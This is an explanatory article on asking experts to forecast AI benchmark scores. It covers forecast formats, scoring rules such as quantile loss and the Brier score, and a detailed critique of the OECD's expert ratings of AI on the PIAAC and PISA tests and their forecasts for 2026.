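# Asking experts to predict AI test scores years ahead

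## What a forecast of a test score adds to measuring again

In an expert forecast survey, specialists predict what score artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach on a specific test by a specific date. These forecasts supplement the more common method of testing current systems and then testing their successors a few years later.

Forecasting a test score and measuring again both rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right. In ImageNet, for example, the task is to classify pictures from a large collection. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, note that comparisons on shared public datasets have driven technical progress in AI as well as measuring it. They also warn that work on a single dataset can overstate progress,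 because developers may tune a system to that dataset and little else.

Two scores on the same benchmark, some years apart, show which way performance is moving and how fast. For this kind of repeated assessment, researchers can run current systems on the test or ask experts which questions those systems could answer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy, asked experts about a test of adult skills. In its *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, the experts' majority opinion was that AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. The OECD wanted to repeat such assessments regularly. The foreword to its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) describes a baseline, later monitoring against it, and eventually a "PISA for AI", named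 after the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds.

Those two numbers only cover the period up to 2021. Extending the line at five points a year gives a score of 100% in 2025, but that is already a forecast, one that assumes the pace will hold.

Measuring again also requires that the test stay in use, but benchmarks become less useful over time, usually because of saturation, when the best systems score so near a test's maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, since a better method may still separate the leaders. They rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among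 benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Their index measures how tightly the top five scores cluster and takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have stagnated well below 100%. There is still a large risk that a benchmark chosen now will no longer separate the leading systems in five years.

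Developers may also stop publishing results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Saturation is one likely reason, but the paper notes that a developer may also omit a test because of cost or market positioning.

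### Why ask experts as well

A forecast's target year is the year it predicts, and its horizon is the time between making the forecast and that year. A horizon of several years matters most for decisions that take years to have their full effect. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) lists reshaping education systems as one use for its work on AI. A child who starts school at six in 2026 will leave at eighteen in 2038, so a ministry that rewrites a syllabus is choosing for people who will work alongside the AI of the 2040s. A five-year forecast covers only the first part of the time until then, but that is more than a measurement of today's AI covers.

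Experts may also know things that no published score reflects yet. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe how the OECD developed its method of questioning experts, say that projections generally rest on ongoing research grants, which people have to be involved in research to know about. Some of the OECD's experts added that they often make projections over three to five years in their own grant applications. Their experience is a reason to prefer horizons of this length, and the OECD also thought shorter projections were likely to be more precise because the technology changes so fast. But making such projections often isn't evidence of making them well, and people who apply for grants have a reason to expect their own line of research to succeed.

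Experts can also estimate the pace of progress on a new benchmark in a single survey round. Measuring that pace requires waiting for a second set of scores, because one set shows no trend. Surveys take a modest amount of the experts' time. In the first three rounds of a standing panel that began in 2025, participants spent a median of 44 minutes per survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They also wrote more than 460,000 words giving their reasons, which a table of scores does not supply.

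Forecasts also show how much experts disagree. Headlines usually report only the median forecast, which half of the forecasters are above and half below. Baret and colleagues think it vital to show policy makers where computer scientists disagree as well. Disagreement between experts differs from the uncertainty of each one. If ten people all answer 70%, each with a range from 30% to 95%, they agree perfectly but are all very uncertain. A report that printed only their central answers would make them look confident.

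Finally, a dated numerical forecast creates a record that others can check. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the same panel's complaint that earlier surveys offered opinions but rarely quantified them comprehensively, which hampered both policy guidance and evaluation. A written forecast also helps readers judge whether a jump in scores was a surprise, because it records what informed people expected beforehand. Without that record, people may wrongly remember having expected the jump.

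A forecast is a judgement, so it can carry the shared habits and blind spots of the people asked. Nobody can score it until the target year arrives, and by then a different generation of systems may be taking the test. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) write in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most earlier attempts to forecast AI had not been very effective, and suggest that vague targets, such as "machine intelligence" in general, may be the reason. They cite as an exception the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who extrapolated chess ratings and correctly predicted in 1995 that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. A benchmark score gives a survey a scale similar to the accepted rating scale in chess.

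Forecasters start from the latest test score and need a later one to check whether they were right. Repeated measurement only records scores up to the present, so anyone who wants an estimate of next year's score has to add a forecast.

### Forms of question, and what makes them resolvable

The simplest approach is to ask an expert for one number, the best score in the target year. Suppose she sees a 70% chance that the score will stay at 50% and a 30% chance that a breakthrough will lift it to 95%. Her median is 50% and her mean is 63.5%, and she could honestly give either. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the person asking must therefore either specify the quantity wanted, such as the median or the mean, or announce the scoring rule in advance. He uses a simulated asset price to show what happens otherwise. A forecaster who knew the true process and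 reported its mean had an average absolute error of 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.96 of a forecaster who wrote down almost zero every day.

A fuller question asks for a median and a range. With a 90% range, for example, the outcome should fall below the lower end one time in twenty and above the upper end one time in twenty. The lower end, median and upper end are then the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the forecaster's belief.

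Forecasters can also express the same belief as the probability of reaching a threshold, such as a score of at least 70% by the end of the target year. A forecaster whose 95% quantile is 80% has in effect given a 5% probability that the score will exceed 80%. Threshold questions suit decisions that depend on a particular level, but the answers give little information about how far above or below that level the score will fall.

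The OECD surveys used a fourth form, in which experts rate whether AI will be able to answer each test item. The OECD argues that experts need to make fewer assumptions about the task when they rate a concrete item, which should make their ratings more consistent with each other. The forecast also depends heavily on how the ratings are combined. Under a majority rule, an item counts as solved when most experts say yes, and the group's forecast is the share of solved items. If six of eleven experts said yes to every item, the forecast would be 100%, although only 55% of the votes were yes.

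Every forecasting question needs a resolution, which is the official decision on the true answer, made under rules fixed in advance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and possible to evaluate unambiguously to be useful. A question about a benchmark therefore has to specify more than the name of the test. When Akhtar and colleagues collected past scores, they found that one benchmark may have several leaderboards with different set-ups and scoring criteria, that many leaderboards lag behind new releases, and that makers revise their tests. Some tests also contain faults. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, many of the tasks that systems often fail have checks that reject correct solutions, so the highest attainable score may be well below 100%.

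A resolvable question specifies the test version, which systems count, the source of the score and the closing date. It should also specify the preparation effort, meaning the time, money, tools and tuning used to get the best score from a system, since two teams can get different results from the same one. It also needs a fallback in case nobody runs the test in the target year. Questions about which test items AI "could" answer are the hardest to settle, because someone has to run the items on a system and decide how hard to try.

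### Scoring, with an invented example

All numbers in this example are invented. The best score on a test is 40% when an expert makes her forecast. For the target year, she gives a median of 60%, a 90% range from 45% to 80%, and a 20% probability that the score will reach 70%. The best score that year turns out to be 75%.

The absolute error is the distance between the forecaster's median and the outcome, here |60 − 75| = 15 points. Bosse (2026) warns in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, a guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, that this measure is appropriate only if the forecaster reported her median.

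Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. Here the score of 75% falls inside the range, but one result means little by itself. Forecasters are calibrated if their stated confidence matches the results over many questions, so their 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten. On twenty independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average eighteen hits, but would get sixteen or fewer about 13% of the time. Questions about AI are rarely independent, because a single new method can raise scores on many tests in the same year.

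Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. A range from 0% to 100% always contains the outcome. *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026) puts the point generally: calibration alone cannot separate an informative forecast from a calibrated but poor one. A good score has to reward narrow ranges too, and the quantile loss, also called pinball loss, does this. For a quantile q at level τ and an outcome y it is

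τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

For the upper end of the expert's range, τ is 0.95 and q is 80, so the loss is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. If the outcome had been 90%, ten points above the range, the loss would have been 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The loss per point is nineteen times as large for an outcome above the upper end as for one below it.

This lopsided penalty rewards the expert for reporting what she believes. If she moves her upper quantile up by a point, her penalty rises by 0.05 whenever the outcome lies below it and falls by 0.95 whenever the outcome lies above. These changes balance on average where she believes that 95% of the probability lies below, so her true 95% quantile is her best answer. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) multiply the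 loss by 2, as does Bosse. This makes the loss for the median equal to the absolute error, but it also means that published figures can differ by a factor of two because of the convention alone.

The usual measure for the threshold question is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The expert gave a 20% chance that the test score would pass 70%, and it did, so the expert's Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

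None of this shows whether the forecast was better than no forecast at all. For that one can compare it with the laziest alternative, that nothing will change:

skill = 1 − |forecast − outcome| / |last score − outcome|

The expert's forecast has a skill of 1 − 15/35 = 0.57. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one no better than predicting "no change" has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The table compares her results with what they would have been if the outcome had been 90%.

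| Measure (invented numbers) | Outcome 75% | Outcome 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the median, in points | 15 | 30 |
| Inside the 90% range? | yes | no |
| Quantile loss at 5% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Quantile loss at 50% | 7.5 | 15 |
| Quantile loss at 95% | 0.25 | 9.5 |
| Brier score for "at least 70%" | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Skill against "no change" | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The Brier score is the same in both columns because the threshold question doesn't measure how far the score went past 70%. The skill figure can also be misleading. When scores rise steeply, "no change" is very easy to beat. For example, with an outcome of 75%, even a forecast of 100% would have had a skill of 0.29. When scores hardly move, the denominator is tiny, so a small error produces a large negative number. If scores don't move, the skill is undefined.

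Bracher and colleagues advise looking at forecast accuracy scores separately for each horizon, because those for distant dates tend to vary more and can dominate an average over many questions. A survey that mixes one-year and five-year questions can look bad almost entirely because of the five-year ones.

### Errors near 0% and 100%

Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring forecast error near the ends of the scale. A forecast of 50% with an outcome of 58% and a forecast of 90% with an outcome of 98% are both wrong by eight points. In the first case, the system failed 42 times in a hundred instead of the expected 50, which is a modest difference. In the second, it failed twice instead of ten times, so the forecaster expected five times as many failures as there were.

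The log-odds transformation corrects for this by replacing a score p, written as a fraction, with ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% becomes 0, 58% becomes 0.32, 90% becomes 2.20 and 98% becomes 3.89. The error between 50% and 58% is now 0.32, and the error between 90% and 98% is 1.69, about five times as large.

Switching from percentage points to log-odds also changes a forecast's skill. If the last score before the second forecast was 80%, the second forecast's skill drops from 0.56 to 0.32. In the earlier example, where the scores stay nearer the middle of the scale, skill drops only from 0.57 to 0.54.

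Coverage stays the same when scores are converted to another scale that preserves their order, because an outcome inside a range on one scale is inside it on the other. The quantile loss changes in size but remains proper. Gneiting shows that a given quantile is the best answer under a family of losses, which includes the quantile loss computed after any such conversion.

The log-odds transformation magnifies small accidents near the ceiling. The standard error of a score s on a test with n questions is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). On a test of 100 questions, that is 5 points at a score of 50% and 1.4 points at 98%, so an eight-point miss is much harder to attribute to chance near the top. But one more correct answer, from 98 to 99, moves the log-odds by 0.70, more than twice the change from 50% to 58%. A few wrong entries in the answer key can move them as much. At exactly 100% the log-odds are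 undefined, so the scorer has to adopt a convention, such as adding half a question to both the right and the wrong answers. For a test close to saturation, it is safest to report the error on both scales, along with the number of questions.

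## How the OECD asked experts to rate AI on an adult skills test

The OECD has used tests it designed for people in three expert surveys about AI. The first two, in 2016 and 2021–22, used a test of adult skills. The third, in 2022, used science questions written for 15-year-olds. In all three, computer scientists read the questions one at a time and judged whether AI could answer them. In the two adult skills surveys, the OECD also asked whether AI would be able to answer them in 2026. The resulting scores depend on what the experts knew, what kind of AI system they imagined and how the OECD counted their answers.

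### The test and its difficulty levels

The Survey of Adult Skills tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers among people aged 16 to 65. It is better known as PIAAC, after the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies. About 250,000 people in 39 countries and economies took it between 2011 and 2018. The literacy questions use everyday texts such as job postings and emails, and the numeracy questions cover tasks such as managing a budget or reading a chart.

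The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* explains how the test is scored. Each question has a difficulty score on a 500-point scale, based on the share of people who answer it correctly, and people are scored on the same scale. A person has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals their own score. The OECD divides the scale into six levels, from below Level 1 up to Level 5. For an easy literacy question, readers have to find one piece of information in a short text. At Levels 4 and 5, they have to draw inferences from long texts that also contain tempting wrong answers.

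An adult who scores in the middle of Level 2 can answer 92% of the Level 1 questions, about two-thirds of the Level 2 questions and 26% of the Level 3 questions, according to the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*. In literacy, 54% of adults in the participating OECD countries score below Level 3 and 10% score above it.

These levels describe how hard questions are for people, which may differ from how hard they are for a machine. One numeracy question involves counting packaged bottles in a picture. Most adults find this easy, but the experts gave AI their lowest rating on it because the packaging makes many of the bottles unrecognisable to a machine. A low score on such a question shows a weakness in computer vision rather than in counting, although the test reports it as numeracy.

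The test also has few hard questions. Only 12 of the 57 literacy questions and six of the 56 numeracy questions are at Level 4 or above. If the experts change their verdict on one hard numeracy question, AI's score at that level moves by 17 points.

### The 2016 pilot

*Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) reports on the pilot study. Eleven computer scientists attended a two-day meeting in May 2016, hosted by the Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science. Their fields included language processing, reasoning and computer vision. They had received the questions in advance and rated AI on each one with Yes, No or Maybe. Elliott was particularly interested in techniques that researchers had demonstrated but few workplaces had adopted.

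According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), some experts answered "Maybe" because they didn't know, while others meant a hesitant yes. Leaving these answers out of the count is reasonable for the first group but discards yes votes from the second.

The pilot also included a ten-year forecast, but the OECD's report on the pilot analysed ratings for 2026 from only three of the 11 computer scientists, so two people were enough for a majority. Baret and colleagues later described the pilot's horizons as five years and 10 to 20 years, which doesn't match the target year in the original report.

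### The 2021 follow-up

For the follow-up, the OECD again recruited 11 experts. Six had taken part in the pilot, and the original group had recommended most of the five newcomers. This gave the two surveys some continuity, though people may well recommend colleagues who think as they do.

The experts received the test materials a week before the survey opened and then had two weeks to complete it online. For each of the 113 questions, they rated their confidence that AI could carry out the task. The options were 0% (AI cannot do it), 25%, 50% (maybe), 75%, 100% (AI can do it) and "Don't know". They could also explain each rating in writing. Finally, they rated AI's expected ability to answer the same question in 2026.

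The five-point scale mixes an expert's view of AI with her confidence in that view. An answer of 75% means that she thinks AI can probably do the task, not that a system would get the question right three times out of four.

Ten days after the survey, the experts met online for four hours. Each had a handout showing their own ratings next to the group average, and they spent most of the discussion on the questions they had disagreed on. Afterwards they could change their survey answers.

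This procedure is a modified version of the Delphi method. In a classical Delphi survey, experts answer separately and anonymously, then see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. They repeat this until they reach a consensus. Answering alone protects them from pressure to conform or from a dominant colleague, while the feedback lets them learn from each other. The OECD allowed much more contact, including a shared mailing list while the survey was open, because perhaps only one expert in the group would know of a system that could do a particular task, and that person needed a way to tell the others.

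None of the 11 experts revised their ratings. Baret and colleagues suggest that the experts had already explained at the meeting how they would change their answers, and that it was impractical to have them answer so many questions again. The published numbers therefore come from the first round, and what the experts learned at the meeting shaped the OECD's written account but not the scores.

The OECD cut the forecast horizon from ten years to five for the follow-up, mainly because researchers were used to five-year periods from their grant applications. The follow-up came five years after the pilot, so the forecasts in both surveys are for 2026. We can therefore compare a ten-year and a five-year forecast of the same thing, although the ten-year forecast came from only three people.

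### A million dollars and a year

By 2021, nobody had built an AI system specifically to take PIAAC, and the OECD had no reason to expect anyone would, so the experts had to imagine one. The OECD told them to assume that a research team had USD 1 million and one year to adapt current techniques to the test, for example by training a system on similar questions. A technique counted as current if the research literature already covered it well enough. The experts were to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

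If the preparation effort were not fixed, one expert might rate the best product on the market while another might rate what a large company could achieve with unlimited money.

But the experts had doubts about the amount. The more optimistic ones thought a budget of over USD 10 million would be enough for a system to master the literacy test. The pessimists replied that money wasn't the obstacle, because a general system for literacy needed major advances in language processing. Experts also proposed assuming an effort the size of a major commercial AI project and ignoring trivial obstacles such as having to click on an answer. The OECD adopted these suggestions in its 2022 surveys.

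In September 2022, the OECD asked four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate the numeracy questions, and it pooled their answers with those of the first 11 experts. The combined results are harder to interpret because the two groups gave their ratings nine months apart, under different instructions, while AI was advancing quickly.

Assuming a preparation effort also makes the forecasts harder to check later. If a general-purpose system fails a question in 2026, an expert who said yes may still have been right, because a year of tuning might have fixed the problem. A success is easier to interpret, since a system that passes without special preparation would presumably also pass with it.

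### From ratings to a test score

To calculate AI's score, the OECD counted ratings of 0% and 25% as No and ratings of 75% and 100% as Yes. It left out Maybe and "Don't know" and applied the majority rule to the remaining votes. It excluded questions with a tied vote, so the score is the share of the other questions that a majority said AI could solve.

The OECD also calculated two weighted versions. In the first, a 75% rating counts as three-quarters of a Yes and a 25% rating as three-quarters of a No. The second also counts a Maybe as half a Yes. Weighting makes a majority harder to reach. If six of 11 experts answer 75% and the other five answer 0%, there are 4.5 Yes votes and five No votes, and neither is more than half of 11. In numeracy, the number of questions with a majority fell from 53 to 42 under the first weighting and to 48 under the second.

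As a stricter check, the OECD looked only at questions on which at least two-thirds of the experts agreed. For the hardest literacy questions, this made AI's score less cautious, raising it from 70% to 86%, because it removed three disputed questions and left only seven.

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Ten experts rate a test, and each answers either 0% to every question or 100% to every question.

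| Experts who say yes to every question | Average rating | Majority measure | Two-thirds measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 100% | no result |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | no result | no result |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 0% | no result |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

If two of the six experts in the second row change their minds, the majority measure drops from 100% to 0%, while the average falls by 20 points.

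A group with no optimists can also produce the same headline figure. Suppose each of the ten experts says yes to 60% of the questions, but they choose different ones, so that every question still gets six yes votes. The majority measure is again 100%, although every expert expects AI to fail 40% of the test.

If a claim that "AI will solve the whole test" rests on a majority measure of 100%, it means that more experts said yes than no on each question, even if no expert expected a perfect score. Counting 75% as a full Yes further widens the gap between the majority measure and the scores experts expect. An expert who answers 75% to all 57 literacy questions expects AI to get about 43 of them right, but her answers count as 57 votes for success.

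The OECD preferred the majority rule because it produces a percentage of solved questions, which can be compared with an adult's result on the same test. An average rating only measures how confident the experts are and has no human equivalent. The OECD also considered the majority measures robust because they rest on a consensus, which is a fair argument for literacy but a poor one for numeracy.

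### Two camps in numeracy

At least two-thirds of the experts agreed on 48 of the 57 literacy questions, but on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions. With the weighted versions, the numeracy figure drops to eight or three, which the OECD calls clearly insufficient for evaluating AI.

The experts split into opposing groups on numeracy. Of the 15 who rated it, five gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four between 80% and 100%. Both sides were fairly confident, as only 12% of the numeracy answers were Maybe or "Don't know", compared with 20% in literacy. A single vote often decided whether AI "could" answer a question, and the OECD describes the resulting conclusions as arbitrary. By majority vote, AI had become worse at numeracy since 2016.

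Most of this disagreement arose because the experts imagined different systems. One question shows a salesperson's logbook and asks for the travel expenses of her last trip. The answer requires multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. Some experts gave high ratings because, they argued, a team could train a system on many similar tables. Others accepted that this would work for the logbook but gave low ratings because they doubted that the same system could also answer all the other numeracy questions.

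The OECD had explicitly asked for one system per subject, so the experts who judged each question separately were not following the instructions. But their interpretation reflected AI research at the time, when researchers mostly built systems for narrowly defined problems. An optimist in the group proposed a design that technically met the instructions, in which a sorting program would recognise the type of question and pass it to one of several specialised systems. The experts thought this was feasible with enough training data, but that small changes to the tasks could make it fail.

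Literacy raised the same problem in a milder form. Some experts thought a system could find many answers by matching the wording of the question to a passage in the text. Others thought a system that could handle the whole test, and similar questions outside it, would have to interpret what the text meant. The problem was worse in numeracy because the questions come in more formats, including maps, tables and images, and because researchers had paid less attention to such tasks. The first 11 experts expected current systems to struggle with the numeracy questions because few people had tried to solve them with AI, not because they considered the questions inherently harder for AI.

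Before the four specialists began in September 2022, the OECD tried to settle the matter by giving them a fuller description of the skills involved and nine example questions, and by asking them to describe a system for the whole test before rating it. The specialists found the task clear, but their ratings still diverged. One gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ones, and the other two were in the middle.

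This time they disagreed about whether to count progress during the preparation year. Several language models for quantitative problems had appeared since the first round, including Google's Minerva. The three specialists with middle to high ratings argued that AI was so close to solving the test that an engineering project would probably succeed in less than a year. The fourth rated existing techniques, which could not yet solve the test, though he too thought that AI would probably solve it within a year. The four therefore gave very different ratings even though they largely agreed about what would happen. The OECD concluded that the instructions needed a shorter time frame.

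The same ambiguity can affect the forecasts. If the preparation year starts in 2026, a rating for 2026 describes a system finished in 2027, so a forecast made in 2021 covers six years instead of five.

### The PISA science survey

In 2022, the OECD tried a different way of collecting expert ratings, using 20 published science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. Twelve experts from its existing group rated the questions online and then discussed them, much as before. The OECD then surveyed 33 new people, who had a month to answer and no contact with each other. Answering separately avoids social pressure, but also prevents experts from sharing what they know.

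The new group rated AI on a continuous scale from 0% to 100% instead of choosing one of five points. The OECD also replaced the majority rule with the average of all ratings. This removes the sudden jumps in the table above, but the result is the experts' average confidence, which isn't directly comparable with a student's score. The OECD's accounts differ on whether the survey included a forecast. The chapter on education tests mentions a five-year forecast, while Baret and colleagues mention five-year forecasts only for PIAAC.

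Recruitment was difficult. Baret and colleagues report that 63 of the 189 people contacted showed interest and 33 completed the survey, 15 of them graduate students. The researchers randomly varied what they offered the experienced scientists. More than half of those offered a fee of EUR 800 took part, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report.

The new group's average confidence was 5 to 11 points lower than the existing experts', depending on question difficulty. The OECD considered the results similar and decided that more experts added no value. This may be true for science, the subject it tested, but larger groups were least likely to help there because experts' individual averages had a standard deviation of only about 16 points. If the experts were a random sample, the standard error of the group average would be about 4.6 points with 12 people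 and 2.8 with 33. In the first numeracy round, the standard deviation was 35 points, so going from 11 to 33 people would have cut the standard error from about 10.6 points to 6.1.

Researchers also compared the ratings from the science survey with the performance of a real system. They ran GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI released in March 2022, on 16 of the questions, and it solved 12. If an average rating above 50% confidence counts as a prediction of success, the experts correctly predicted the result on 13 of the 16. The OECD took this as evidence that experts can judge current AI correctly, but predicting success on every question would have been correct for 12. The experts had also rated an imagined system with some preparation, whereas GPT-3.5 was an existing general-purpose model.

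After these surveys, the OECD relied less on expert ratings and turned to direct measurements of AI systems. The surveys had taken more time and money than it expected, and the experts kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings. The OECD still wanted small groups of experts to select and interpret those results, and to judge AI on tasks that no benchmark covered.

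## What the OECD's experts predicted for 2026, and what happened

The OECD's adult skills surveys tracked AI through repeated ratings and forecasts for 2026. The two methods showed the same trend in literacy but contradicted each other in numeracy, where the forecasts were probably more accurate.

### Literacy: a rise that small groups can barely prove

Between 2016 and 2021, the share of literacy questions that most experts thought AI could answer rose from 55% to 80%. The experts already thought in 2016 that AI could answer all the questions at Level 1 and below, so the rise came from the harder ones. At Level 2, the share reached 93% in 2021, up from 71%. It gained 20 points at Level 3, to reach 68%, and 50 points on the hardest questions, those at Level 4 and above, to reach 70%. For comparison, the OECD calculates that an average adult answers 50% of the test correctly, an adult at Level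 3 67%, and an adult at Level 4 86%.

Only six of the 11 experts took part in both surveys, but this turnover is unlikely to have caused the rise and may even have made it look smaller. Among those six, the share of solvable questions rose by 37 points, from 48% to 85%, compared with 25 points for the full groups. The five who left after 2016 had given middling to high ratings. Of the five who replaced them, two gave the lowest ratings in the 2021 group, two gave the highest and one was in the middle.

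The statistical evidence is weaker than the OECD makes it sound. The OECD compared the experts' average ratings in the two years with a t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. It calls the increase significant at p = 0.08, although the usual cut-off is 0.05. That p-value also appears to be one-sided, meaning that it counts only chance increases. The usual two-sided test, which also counts chance decreases, gives about 0.15. For the six returning experts, the OECD reports p = 0.05, and the two-sided value is about 0.10. With so few people, the test could easily miss a real improvement, so these p-values are weak evidence either way.

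One of the six, Vasile Rus, gave lower literacy ratings in 2021 than in 2016. He explained that in 2021 he had imagined a more general system, one that could handle literacy tasks as flexibly as a person, and that his view of the technology hadn't worsened. The difference between his 2016 and 2021 ratings therefore doesn't measure progress.

The OECD also pointed out that the rise matches the appearance of large pre-trained language models such as GPT and BERT in 2018, which it said suggests that the experts had a solid grasp of the task. But the experts knew about these models when they gave their ratings, so the match isn't an independent check. Still, the direction of change in literacy is hard to doubt, because five of the six returning experts raised their ratings, and the rise also appears when the OECD averages the ratings instead of counting majorities.

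### Numeracy: a fall that depends on one person

In the 2021–22 survey, the majority of the 15 experts thought AI could answer 67% of the numeracy questions at Level 1 and below, 75% at Level 2, 63% at Level 3 and 40% at Level 4 and above. The overall figure was 66%, down 14 percentage points from 2016. The fall was 35 points at Level 4 and above, where the experts reached a majority on five questions and thought AI could answer two of them. The OECD first reported a fall of 19 points at Level 3, but its later volume on methods gives 16.

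The OECD called the decline implausible. The experts' discussion suggested that AI's numeracy had hardly changed over the five years. Confusion over what kind of system to imagine is one possible explanation. The OECD suggests another, that the experts may have overestimated AI in 2016, when there was little research on problems like these. The experts were more certain in the follow-up, when 18% of the numeracy questions drew three or more uncertain answers, compared with about half in 2016. But they agreed less, and the average majority shrank from 74% to 62% of those who gave a definite answer.

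The six returning experts again give a different picture. By their majority vote, AI's score rose from around 70% to 86% at Level 2 and below, from 54% to 93% at Level 3, and from 20% to 60% at Level 4 and above. The OECD also published their individual average ratings for numeracy:

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% | +47 |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% | +38 |
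| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% | +29 |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% | +7 |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% | −3 |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% | −68 |

The average change is a rise of 8 points, which is far from significant (p = 0.65, this time two-sided). Without Rus, the rise is 24 points. As with literacy, he explained that he had assumed a more general system. His reading of the instructions alone reduces the measured rise by about two-thirds.

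The OECD concluded that changes in AI's numeracy are hard to define because the result depends on which experts one counts. The same survey could be used to support a rise, a fall or no change in AI's ability to do everyday mathematics.

### The projections for 2026

The forecasts were much more uniform. The table shows them for the harder questions, next to the ratings of AI at the time. The 2016 ratings for numeracy come from adding the reported declines to the later ratings.

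| Questions | AI in 2016 | AI in 2021–22 | 2026, as forecast in 2016 | 2026, as forecast in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | about 82% | 63% | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | about 75% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Davis, Forbus and Graesser made the 2016 forecasts. In 2021, all 11 experts predicted AI's performance on each question, and the majority expected it to be able to answer every question in both subjects. The four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who joined in September 2022, gave a single rating for the whole numeracy test. Their forecast was also 100%.

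The 2016 forecast of 40% for the hardest numeracy questions was far below what the full group thought AI could already do that year. The three forecasters had given the lowest numeracy ratings of the 11 experts, so their forecast started from a lower base and did not predict a decline. This makes it difficult to say what the OECD gained by shortening the horizon from ten years to five. The later forecast was more optimistic, but it came from a larger, less sceptical group that had seen five more years of research. All three forecasters took part again in 2021, so the OECD could have removed the difference in membership by comparing the three experts' earlier and later forecasts, but it compared only the groups.

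To explain their optimism about literacy, the experts cited heavy investment and research in language processing. For numeracy, they cited new benchmarks for mathematical reasoning, language models adapted to quantitative problems, and work on systems that process images as well as text. Scores on MATH, one of these benchmarks, soon rose much faster than participants in a forecasting contest had expected.

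Both camps in the numeracy debate seemed to agree that a collection of narrow systems could pass the test, but that no one could yet build a system with general mathematical ability. The experts could therefore expect a perfect score without expecting AI to match people's numeracy in general. The OECD also warned that an AI system with the same test score as an adult may not handle everyday tasks as flexibly as that adult.

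The OECD's executive summary left out most of this caution. It said that, according to experts, AI would be able to solve both entire tests by 2026, and it gave no probability or range. An adult at Level 4 gets 90% of the numeracy questions right, so this prediction put AI above all but the most skilled adults.

### What each method told a reader in 2023

The OECD published the ratings and the forecasts together in 2023. For literacy, a reader who extended the trend in the ratings would have reached the same conclusion as the experts, so the forecasts mainly confirmed that the experts saw no obstacle ahead.

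Extending the earlier 14-point fall in numeracy would have put AI at 52% in 2026, while the experts predicted 100%. The discussion among the four specialists helps explain the gap, because they agreed more easily on where the technology was heading than on how to rate it in September 2022.

The OECD estimated that 27% of workers use numeracy every day and have skills at or below Level 2, which AI had roughly reached on most questions. If AI could solve the whole test, the comparable group would be everyone who uses numeracy daily, or 50% of workers. In literacy, the share would rise from 59% to 70%. These are the workers whose skills AI might match, but the OECD stressed that adoption also depends on costs, regulation and social acceptance.

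The forecasts also stayed relevant for longer than the assessment of "current" AI. Experts gave most of the ratings in December 2021 and the rest in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The assessment was therefore out of date by the time readers saw it, when 2026 was still three years away.

But the ratings by level contained detail that the forecasts lacked. For example, the experts rated AI lower on the easiest numeracy questions than on those at Level 2, the reverse of the human pattern. A forecast of 100% at every level can't show which questions AI will solve last, or whether it will reach that score in 2023 or in December 2026.

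### Direct tests of AI models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published results for a current AI model on the full PIAAC test. The forecasts therefore remain unresolved, even though their target year is nearly over. The best available evidence comes from PISA, on which the OECD has tested OpenAI's GPT models.

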